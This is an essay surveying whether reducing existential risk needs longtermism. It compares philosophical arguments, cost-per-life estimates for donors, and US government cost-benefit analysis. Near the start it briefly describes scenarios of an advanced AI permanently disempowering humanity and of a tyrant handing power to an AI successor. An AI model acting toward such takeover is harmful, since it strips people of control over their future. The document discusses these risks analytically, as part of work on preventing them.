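# Does the case for reducing existential risk need longtermism?

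## What longtermism claims, and what it could mean to need it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual candidates. Many people who work on these dangers justify their work by appealing to longtermism, the view that safeguarding future generations ought to be among our most important moral aims. Far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and a catastrophe could prevent them from existing. Others support the work but not that justification. The AI researcher Neel Nanda and the blogger Scott Alexander both argued in 2022 that the danger to people alive today is reason enough.

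### Extinction and other catastrophes

Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe, but not the only one. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, quote Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as a "risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and give two cases in which people survive. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or an advanced AI might permanently disempower humanity while leaving some humans alive. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe a permanent tyranny in which an authoritarian leader gets superintelligent AI first, uses an AI police force and army to end all opposition, and hands power to an AI successor built to share his goals. Such a society could be large and last as long as civilisation does.

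A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but may leave survivors who recover. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who have written on how much governments should spend to guard against such disasters, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. A war on that scale would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, but a coup that killed almost no one could be one if the resulting regime lasted forever. Someone who counts only people now alive will probably fear the war more, while someone concerned with humanity's potential will fear the coup more.

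### The argument for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Its standard defence is a paper by Greaves and MacAskill, a later version of which is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They define the far future as everything from about a century ahead. Their claim covers decisions such as how a society spends unrestricted money or which career a graduate picks. In these decisions, they argue, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. This claim is comparative, and they do not say that the good we can do now is small.

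Greaves and MacAskill's argument has three premises, and it starts with the size of the future. If humanity lasts a million years, roughly the span of a mammalian species, with 10 billion lives in each century, then 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) people are still to come. Settling the solar system would raise the figure to 10²⁷, and digital minds spread across the Milky Way would raise it to 10⁴⁵. The argument uses the expected number of future people, which is the average of the possibilities weighted by their probabilities, so large possibilities dominate it. A 50% chance that nobody comes after us only halves the expected number. A 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies the 10¹⁴ by a hundred. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴ for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

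The next claim, equal weight, is that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the argument would fail given even a modest rate of pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Most moral philosophers reject such a preference. Economists are less united. In a survey the paper cites, 38% of specialists in discounting agreed with a zero rate.

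Giving future people equal weight makes extinction a loss to them only if a life that never begins counts as a loss. On this question, Greaves and MacAskill start from total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and extinction leaves no unborn person worse off. Greaves and MacAskill concede this about extinction and turn to the AI scenarios, where a large population exists either way but its quality of life differs. So when population ethics is in doubt, their case depends more on preventing tyranny and AI takeover than on preventing extinction.

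The remaining premise is that we can affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that some states of the world persist once the world has entered them, in reply to the objection that the effects of anything we do fade out. Extinction is one such state, because humanity would not evolve a second time, and a surviving humanity may be another. An action that shifts the odds between them therefore has lasting effects.

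They then estimate how many lives $100 would save. Insecticide-treated bednets, their comparison, save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce that risk by at least 1%, or one in 100,000 in absolute terms. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, this does at least as much good as saving a billion lives, or 100 lives per $100. They do similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids.

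| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, in the right-hand column, asteroid detection falls far short of bednets and pandemic spending falls slightly short. Only AI beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists, and the 1% is their own judgement. That judgement is about 2021, when few people worked on the problem, and they call this neglect crucial to the argument. Asteroid detection and pandemic spending beat bednets only if more people will live in the future than would live in a million years on Earth at the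 present population.

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, accounts for our influence getting harder to predict over time and still finds that longtermist projects do well in expected value. But on some plausible views of the world, they do better than the alternatives only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Greaves and MacAskill regard this reliance on tiny probabilities as one of the likelier ways for their argument to fail, and as more worrying for individuals than for societies. At the rate in their AI example, a $10,000 gift lowers the risk by one in ten billion.

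### Four positions on the future

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends a weaker claim, that "positively influencing the longterm future is a key moral priority of our time". Because the claim is about *a* key priority rather than *the* key priority, a government that accepted it could spend heavily on the far future and even more on its present citizens.

Views about how much future people matter range from weak to strong. The weakest is that only people who already exist count. The next is a moderate concern for posterity, which holds that future people matter and that we should not leave them a ruined climate, but that their interests are one consideration among many. Longtermism is stronger than this, and strong longtermism is the strongest.

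Someone can reject longtermism and still care about people not yet born, though people arguing about existential risk often overlook this position. If someone discounts future welfare at 1% a year, a person living a century from now still gets more than a third of the weight of a person today, while one living a thousand years from now gets about one twenty-thousandth. That discount rate is enough to rule out strong longtermism, but it leaves plenty of concern for our grandchildren.

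One can also accept a form of longtermism without treating all generations as equals. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues from rights and duties rather than total welfare. Floris calls people of the distant future "expected persons", who are likely enough to exist that we can wrong them now. But we value expected persons only because we value actual ones, so Floris gives present people higher status and more stringent rights. A generation choosing between limiting severe climate damage two thousand years ahead and some trivial comfort for itself ought to limit the damage, because the future interest is weighty enough to override the difference in status. If the same money would feed people who are going hungry today, and the two interests weigh the same, present people come first. Floris therefore accepts longtermism in the weaker sense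 but rejects strong longtermism.

The first half of that conclusion looks safer than the second. Even if a future person counted for a tenth of a present one, 10¹⁴ of them would outweigh 8 billion of us by more than a thousand to one, provided that claims can be added together. To block strong longtermism, Floris also has to compare claims in pairs instead of adding them. Greaves and MacAskill resist that method because it makes it hard to explain why anyone should vote or cut their carbon emissions, where the benefit to each other person is tiny. Floris's main example also concerns people who will exist and fare badly, whereas extinction raises the harder question of whether anyone has a right to come into existence.

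### Parfit's comparison

The philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a comparison that separates these positions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* lists his three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but people disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit thought it was the difference between the 99% war and extinction, though he expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war.

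With 8 billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would also kill the remaining 80 million. If only present people count, the difference between peace and that war is 99 times as large as the difference between that war and extinction.

Strong longtermists who count unborn lives as a loss give the opposite answer, that the step from the 99% war to extinction is the bigger one. Even on the restricted estimate, extinction would prevent 10¹⁴ future lives, more than twelve thousand times the number killed in the 99% war. This answer assumes that the survivors recover. If the 99% war had a better than even chance of slowly leading to extinction, most of the expected loss would come from the step from peace to war, so a strong longtermist would have to call that step the bigger one.

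People who hold the weaker form of longtermism will usually agree with Parfit too, though their view doesn't determine how far. Those who also hold a person-affecting view need not agree with him at all.

Someone moderately concerned for posterity could judge either the war or the further step to extinction to be the greater loss, depending on how far into the future their concern extends. Eighty million survivors would take generations to repopulate the world, so over a single century most of the missing births would result from the war, not from extinction. Suppose, crudely, that recovery takes three centuries, that hardly anyone is born in the meantime, and that each normal century holds 10 billion lives. The step to extinction is then the greater loss only for someone whose concern extends about seven centuries or more.

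Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the British public about a version of Parfit's comparison in which 80% of people are killed instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23% thought the step from 80% killed to extinction was the greater one. The share rose to 50% when people were reminded that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and to 77% when they were told that the future would be very good. So people may give the usual answer as much because they aren't thinking about the future as because they have decided it counts for little. Yet when a separate American sample rated how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, the average was 6 out of 7. Most people seem to want extinction prevented without sharing Parfit's reason for finding it uniquely bad.

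### Four questions in one

Asking whether the case needs longtermism can mean asking whether the work would be worth doing at all without it. That requires only that the benefits exceed the costs, so a large enough threat to people now alive could justify the work under any of the four positions.

The question can also be whether governments should pay to reduce existential risk. To deserve its budget, a programme has to do about as well as the other safety measures the same government already buys. It does not have to be the best of the thousands of things the government funds.

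Donors and people choosing a career face a stricter test, because money given to one cause cannot go to another and most people have one career at a time. For them, reducing existential risk has to do more good than the best alternative, and bednets, at $4,000 per life saved, set a high standard. Longtermism adds the most to the case here, because a larger future multiplies the value of reducing existential risk but doesn't change the near-term value of a bednet.

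The public seems to treat these questions separately. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

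Longtermism may also affect which measures we choose. Two people can agree that a government should spend a billion dollars on the threat of nuclear war but disagree about how to spend it. A sealed refuge for a few thousand people would do almost nothing for the billions outside, but it might be the only thing that keeps Parfit's 99% war from killing everyone. Someone who counts only present people would rather spend the money on preventing the war, or on food for those who live through it.

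## Careers and donations if only people alive today count

Neel Nanda works on AI safety and does not consider himself a longtermist. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (February 2022), he argued that two factual claims justify most of what people do about existential risk: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and engineered disease has at least a 0.1% chance. He was writing for the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Its introductory courses spent a lot of time on the moral weight of future generations, which Nanda thought was an unnecessary distraction because anyone who accepts the two claims already has enough reason to act. A 1% chance that everyone dies is alarming on most reasonable moral views, and with 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

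The 1% is a lower bound, and Nanda's own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He was less sure about disease, which is not his field. Extinction means killing everyone, including people as isolated as Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines, and he found it easier to see how AI could do that than how a pandemic could. The distinction between extinction and the collapse of civilisation mattered little to him, because he would gladly spend his life preventing either, but he noted that it matters far more to a longtermist.

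Nanda calls both claims weird and says newcomers are right to doubt them. He adds that longtermism may matter much more to the case for anyone who rejects them. His argument also assumes that it makes sense to devote a career to preventing a disaster that may never happen. He compares this with building bridges and planes, where a 0.1% chance of failure would be far too high. He grants that a reasonable person could accept all of this and still think global poverty, climate change or factory farming is a bigger problem.

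That last concession is important because the size of the risk alone doesn't show that working on it beats the alternatives. We also need to know how much one more person or dollar would reduce the risk. When readers pressed Nanda on this, he answered that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working on the problem. That is a good reason to expect easy gains, though some people in both fields believe that careless work makes the danger worse.

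Scott Alexander made much the same case in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (April 2022) and put more weight on timing. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 might therefore die of it, along with everyone they know, and they need no theory about people in the year 30,000 to want to prevent that. Alexander thought longtermism rarely reaches different conclusions from "thoughtful short-termism", which plans for roughly the next hundred years, and that the differences seldom affect practice. His exceptions were projects that raise economic growth very slightly for centuries, and attempts to change a civilisation's values.

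These forecasts are now more than four years old. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert, assuming that AI will outperform top professionals at all desk work this century, expects this to happen in 2050. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, still puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger gives a similar figure for the next decade in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such numbers, and they are indeed personal judgements. But the worry is no longer weird, since most respondents shared it in a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority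 of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

### What it costs to save a present life

Alexander did two calculations to test whether longtermists and people who count only those alive today would ever choose differently. In one, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, ending it for a billion people is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths, which is also the expected number of deaths prevented by the 1% chance of stopping the war. Someone who counts only present people should be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. Alexander admits that he had to contrive the example to get this result, because almost nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

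Alexander's other calculation is more useful because it gives the most a donor should pay for a given cut in risk. With about 7 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 lives in expectation. The charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends could save as many for about $30 million, so a donor who counts only present people should pay no more than that for a one-in-a-million cut. Alexander doubted that this limit would ever matter, since $30 million could probably buy a much bigger cut.

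Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI imply that reducing existential risk by one in a million could cost as much as $100 million, more than three times Alexander's limit. If only people alive today count, $100 million works out to $12,500 per life saved, far more than it costs to save a life with bednets.

In August 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland made a wider comparison, asking whether existential risk would still rank first for someone who gave future people no weight.

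| Type of work | Lifland's cost per present life saved | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125–1,250 | A proposed threshold for funding projects |
| AI | $375 | A rough guess at progress per dollar, with a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 (equivalent) | An estimate that it does ten times as much good as bednets |
| Engineered disease | $1,000 | A published estimate, lowered about a hundredfold |
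| Nuclear war | $1,250 | An assumed $25 billion to cut the risk by a hundredth |
| Bednets and similar | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

For AI, Lifland began with a guess by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would have to last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion. If the risk is 10%, as Toby Ord estimates, a 1% reduction lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation, at a cost of $375 each.

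This result depends heavily on the assumed 10% risk. At 1%, the lowest risk Nanda thought sufficient, the same calculation gives $3,750 per life saved, only slightly better than bednets. At the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, it gives $37,500. So a 1% risk is just about enough to make the case for a donor, if the guess about progress per dollar is right.

The figure for disease is weaker still. Lifland cites an estimate that $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%. With Ord's 3% risk of an existential catastrophe from disease this century, that comes to $104,167 per life. Because the source of the estimate called it conservative, Lifland thought the true cost might be ten to a hundred times lower. He used the lowest figure, about $1,000, partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. That reason is sensible, but the hundredfold cut is his own judgement, and without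 it bednets save lives for much less money. If the risk is only 0.1%, Nanda's lower bound, even the reduced figure rises to about $30,000.

Lifland said he assumed the same difficulty for nuclear war as for disease, but he lowered the $250 billion only tenfold. Had he lowered it a hundredfold, as he did for disease, preventing nuclear war would have cost $125 per life, much less than preventing extinction by disease. A full nuclear war would kill 5 billion people by the estimate he used, usually without ending humanity, and he put its chance this century at 40%. On these figures, people alive today have more to fear from nuclear war than from an extinction-level plague.

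The "general" figure comes from a proposal for a fund, not from measured results. The fund would look for projects able to cut existential risk by 0.01% for between $100 million and $1 billion. Dividing those sums by 800,000 expected lives gives $125 to $1,250 per life. As a reader pointed out to Lifland, a funder's willingness to pay a certain price does not prove that any project can achieve the reduction at that price. Some of the projects the proposer had in mind would also help civilisation recover after a disaster, which saves few of the people alive when it strikes.

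Lifland concluded from his rough numbers that the options were about equal, give or take a factor of ten to a hundred, and that anyone who strongly prefers reducing existential risk probably needs to care about future people. He also found it suspicious that people who value the future enormously and people who ignore it would recommend the same work.

Diminishing returns weaken the case based on people alive today. A writer for 80,000 Hours replied that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk probably does a lot of good, but that tens or hundreds of billions may follow over the coming decades. A donation now adds to that total, and the writer guessed that its returns are ten to a hundred times lower. For AI, this guess raises the cost per life saved from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500.

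Lifland's estimate also needs a correction for age. He multiplied the risk over a century by the number of people alive in 2022, but many of them will die of something else before any catastrophe comes. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) put the average age of the world's population at 38 and the average time left at 32.5 years. If the risk stays constant for a hundred years, people alive today will on average live through only about a third of that period, which roughly triples the cost of saving one of them. The correction is much smaller if most of the risk falls in the next decade or two. The case for someone who ignores future people therefore depends heavily on AI forecasts, which are unstable. Lifland moved his expected date for human-level AI back in 2025 and forward again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*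 (2026).

Lewis avoided the ageing problem by looking at a single year of spending. He assumed that extinction would take 32.5 years from each of the 7.6 billion people then alive, or 247 billion years of life in total. He put the risk at 1% over the century, or one in 10,000 each year, and supposed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of one year's risk. That would save about 250,000 years of life in expectation, at $4,000 each. When Lewis used ranges for his inputs instead of single values, the average rose to $9,200, with a spread from $1,500 to $26,000. By comparison, saving a young child with 65 years to live for $4,500 costs about $70 per year of life.

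Lewis judged reducing existential risk to be good value, but probably not the best available. It still compared well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare, and Shulman and Thornley's argument for government spending relies on a similar standard. Lewis's simple estimate comes to about $130,000 per life saved, some 350 times Lifland's estimate for reducing AI risk. Lewis assumed a tenth of the risk Lifland did, and about thirty times the cost of reducing it by 1%. Both counted only present people, so the gap comes entirely from disagreement about facts.

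Careers may do better than donations. Suppose someone could give $20,000 a year to bednets for 40 years, saving about 180 people. A researcher would save as many present people, in expectation, by lowering the risk of extinction by one in 45 million. If the 500 people in Nanda's reply together lowered it by one in 90,000, their average contribution would equal the donor's. That seems a small reduction to ask of a whole field, although a newcomer will usually add less than the average.

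The journalist Matthew Yglesias made this last point against Lifland. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), he agrees with Nanda and Alexander that the real dispute is whether AI is likely to kill us soon, since nobody needs philosophy to want to prevent that. But he argues that most people quickly run out of useful things to do about it. He supports work on AI risk but rarely writes about it, because he thinks repeating himself would help no one, and he gives a tenth of his subscription income to GiveWell's fund. On his view, the case based on people alive today can be right about what society should do even if most individuals would do more good elsewhere.

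### Is extinction "extra bad"?

Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people do not choose causes by comparing such estimates. Anyone who took the estimates seriously would also have to ask whether an AI that killed everyone deserves credit for ending animal suffering, and a dozen similar questions. To the extent that he was a longtermist, it was because he thought human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths".

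This concedes Lifland's point. If extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, something besides those deaths must count, and Alexander's original essay had not mentioned it as part of the case. But it could be something other than the welfare of future people. *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists five grounds that Ord gives for reducing the risk: the future, the present, the past, the virtues of a civilisation, and humanity's cosmic significance. For example, someone with no view about the far future could think extinction is especially bad because it would waste what earlier generations built.

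Even if the extra badness of extinction does come from the loss of future people, a donor may not need to count very many of them. If the cost in Lifland's calculation for AI is raised ten- to a hundredfold to allow for diminishing returns, the work matches bednets when extinction would mean losing between 7 billion and 67 billion lives. People alive today account for at most 8 billion, and closer to 3 billion if the danger stays constant all century. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good as “deaths prevented”*, puts the next ten generations at 80 billion people, which is more than the top of that range. Moderate concern for future generations would therefore be enough, as long as it treats people who never get to live as a loss. The writer for 80,000 Hours set a somewhat higher bar, guessing that existential risk becomes the top priority only if future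 generations are worth at least ten to a hundred times as much as the present one, but agreed that this falls short of strong longtermism.

All of this assumes a 10% risk. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, thinks AI is worth working on mainly because the danger is very large and very neglected, and says he would be less convinced if the danger were very small. At a risk of 0.1%, the same calculation would require between 700 billion and 6.7 trillion lives, and ten generations would then fall far short.

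### The best pitch and the best reason

Alexander's essay was partly advice about persuasion. He wrote that philosophers whose real motive is the far future should say so, but that with everyone else he would start from the danger to them and their families. Lifland worried that this could be a little dishonest. If a recruiter cares about existential risk mainly because of future generations, and the case based on people alive today may not beat the alternatives, someone about to commit a career to the work ought to hear the recruiter's real reason.

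On marketing, the evidence mostly supports Alexander. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* in November 2024. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated a set of ideas after seeing only the name, only a description, or both. Longtermism did badly in all three groups. In another, about 1,200 British adults rated names with descriptions on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, reducing global catastrophic risk 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism.

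Part of the gap may come from the wording. The description of longtermism referred to a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the one for catastrophic risk, at least in the American study, listed pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Rethink Priorities warned against reading too much into pilots. Liking an idea also doesn't mean that someone would change careers for it.

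The tests also don't show that people want to hear about their own deaths. In the remaining pilot, about 1,400 Americans saw either a mild or a more controversial description of each of eight causes. For AI, the mild description was about ensuring safety through research and regulation, and the other mentioned human extinction. Respondents generally liked the controversial versions less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise the public for long. It reports tests of messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. So the most effective pitch may leave out both future generations and extinction.

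William MacAskill replied to Alexander in the comments on Alexander's essay in August 2022. He doubted that the danger to people alive today was the more popular message, citing earlier tests in which some appeals to children and grandchildren did well. His main objection was that advocates should promote their goals, not just the means they currently favour. For instance, people who eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which makes many more animals suffer. Similarly, someone who joins the field out of fear for their own life has no reason to stay if AI progress slows and the danger recedes, and no reason to care whether a safe AI permanently locks in bad values.

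*"Longtermist causes" is a tricky classification* (2023) observes that work on AI risk and pandemics had grown a lot, and that many of the people doing it were not significantly motivated by the long-term future. This supports Nanda's claim that people will take up the work without longtermism. It also means that MacAskill's worry applies to a good part of the field.

His other worry was that people who care only about the present might hear how powerful AI could be and decide to rush its development. Advanced AI might cure most diseases or greatly extend life, and they would want it in time to benefit themselves. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of everyone alive. Someone who counts only present people and expects safe AI to end those deaths could accept up to 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get it a year sooner, while a longtermist would rather wait.

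## Government policy if only people alive today count

When a US agency considers a rule that would save lives, it compares the cost with the value of a statistical life, the sum it counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Agencies infer this sum from what people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk, such as the extra wages in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, about 2,600 times what it costs to save a life with bednets. A programme can therefore be a good choice for a government even if it is a poor one for a donor.

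Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this ordinary test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that the US government should spend far more on reducing all three risks, even if future generations do not matter. They name Richard Posner and Seth Baum as forerunners. Posner used cost-benefit analysis on such disasters in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), and Baum argued in 2015 that nobody needs to appeal to the far future to justify more effort against them.

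### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the danger stays constant. Each disaster would kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of at most 9 billion. An American therefore has roughly a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

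They then propose a ten-year package of measures that they estimate would cost under $400 billion. The items they list add up to about $320 billion. Roughly 94% of that would go towards pandemics, paying for vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and nuclear risk would get up to $10 billion each.

| Step | Working | Result |
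|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | Assumed | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | At least 0.055% of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value if the benefit came at once | $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value if it comes after ten years | Discounted at 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | About 80% of the years of life saved | $517 billion |

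Most of these choices are cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, 7% is the highest discount rate that US regulators use, and the calculation leaves out foreigners and smaller disasters. With $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely than 0.1, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

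The weakest input is the estimated risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence would not fit in their chapter. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That explains what the estimate means but gives no reason to believe it. The cautious version also leaves little room for error. If only Americans alive today count, the package must cut risk by 0.077 percentage points to break even, and the estimate is at least 0.1. The break-even cut is 4% of the risk they estimate for the decade, but 42% if Ord's figures are ten times too high.

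Most of the spending doesn't depend on this guess. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. The remaining spending, at most $20 billion for AI and nuclear war, would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 26,000. That seems a modest requirement, although Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would achieve.

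In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones also gives future generations no weight, but he considers AI alone and arrives at much larger sums. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each life is worth $10 million. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year. When Jones varied the inputs across 10 million simulations, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the main case's 15.8% to 29.5%.

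These percentages look too high for the inputs. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove a quarter of the 1% risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of the cost. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each. The formula appears to compare the benefits of ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

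The case for spending is much stronger if risk can be reduced cheaply. Shulman and Thornley assume that spending 1.4% of one year's GDP would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points across all three dangers, which makes each dollar nearly thirty times as effective as in Jones's main case. Both papers use roughly the government's value for American lives. They differ on how much spending reduces risk, and neither has much evidence on that.

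### The government's bar and the donor's

Shulman and Thornley do not compare their package with bednets, but dividing its cost by the expected number of lives saved allows a comparison. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of losing 5 billion people saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. A 0.5-point reduction lowers the cost to $16,000 per life. If only American lives are counted, the smaller reduction costs $2.2 million per life, far below the lowest official value of a life.

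So the same package passes the US government's test but saves fewer lives per dollar than bednets, which save a life for every $4,500. To match bednets, it would have to lower the risk by almost 1.8 percentage points, nearly all the risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. The AI measures might do better alone. If they cost $10 billion, they would have to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 2,250 to match bednets.

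### Overshoot

A longtermist might accept all this and still want governments to spend more on reducing existential risk. Shulman and Thornley advise against asking governments to do so on longtermist grounds. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it justifies far more than the extra spending its supporters usually have in mind. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth a minuscule cut in existential risk. A government that followed this reasoning could pay researchers in slightly risky fields to do something else, or keep trained colonists in settlements permanently cut off from the world. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. No democratic government could keep such a policy going, and Shulman and Thornley think there are moral objections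 to trying.

Ord replied that longtermism does not commit anyone to this. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up. Most people who think that foreigners matter equally already accept such limits. Some of Ord's reasons for preventing extinction, such as the one based on the past, don't involve counting future lives. His budget proposals are also moderate. In *The Precipice* (2020), he wrote that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on existential risks. He suggested raising that at least a hundredfold, until it exceeds spending on ice cream, with 1% as a possible later target.

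Shulman and Thornley replied that they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which multiplies the value of a life by the expected number of future people. They agreed that other arguments avoid overshoot, but said these don't tell a government when to stop spending. An official with a billion dollars needs to know how large a cut in risk would justify spending it. This is a good reason to use cost-benefit analysis for budgets. Their reply also narrows the objection considerably, since a longtermist who accepts Ord's limits can consistently support the same budget.

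Shulman and Thornley also claim that longtermists would lose little by accepting the ordinary test, because policy based on it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy. The most promising measures against AI and pandemics already pass the test, so only less effective measures are left. Each measure also makes the others less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the total risk from 1% to 0.5%. A detection network that halves the second chance would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points on its own, but by only 0.25 once the safer research is in place.

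The reasoning is plausible, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the remaining gap, and the graph that illustrates their claim is not to scale. A strong longtermist may also care about a very small gap. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk by another one in 10,000 is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number alive today. For such a person, the ordinary test is a political compromise, which is largely how Shulman and Thornley recommend it.

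The two policies would also divide a fixed budget differently. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%. A strong longtermist would therefore move some money from nuclear risk to risks from AI and pandemics.

### Refuges

A strong longtermist and a government that counts only people alive today would disagree most clearly about refuges, which are shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. The longtermist would build them, but refuges would normally fail the government's cost-benefit test because they do so little for people alive today.

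Shulman and Thornley try to fit refuges into cost-benefit analysis by counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice did this when it assessed rules on access to public buildings, noting that people who don't use wheelchairs would pay something to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the far future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think would build extensive refuges.

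They want longtermists to persuade the public to care that much, and to ask the government to spend no more than the public is willing to pay. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means the case for refuges depends on some concern for future people, though not very much.

### When taking the risk helps people alive today

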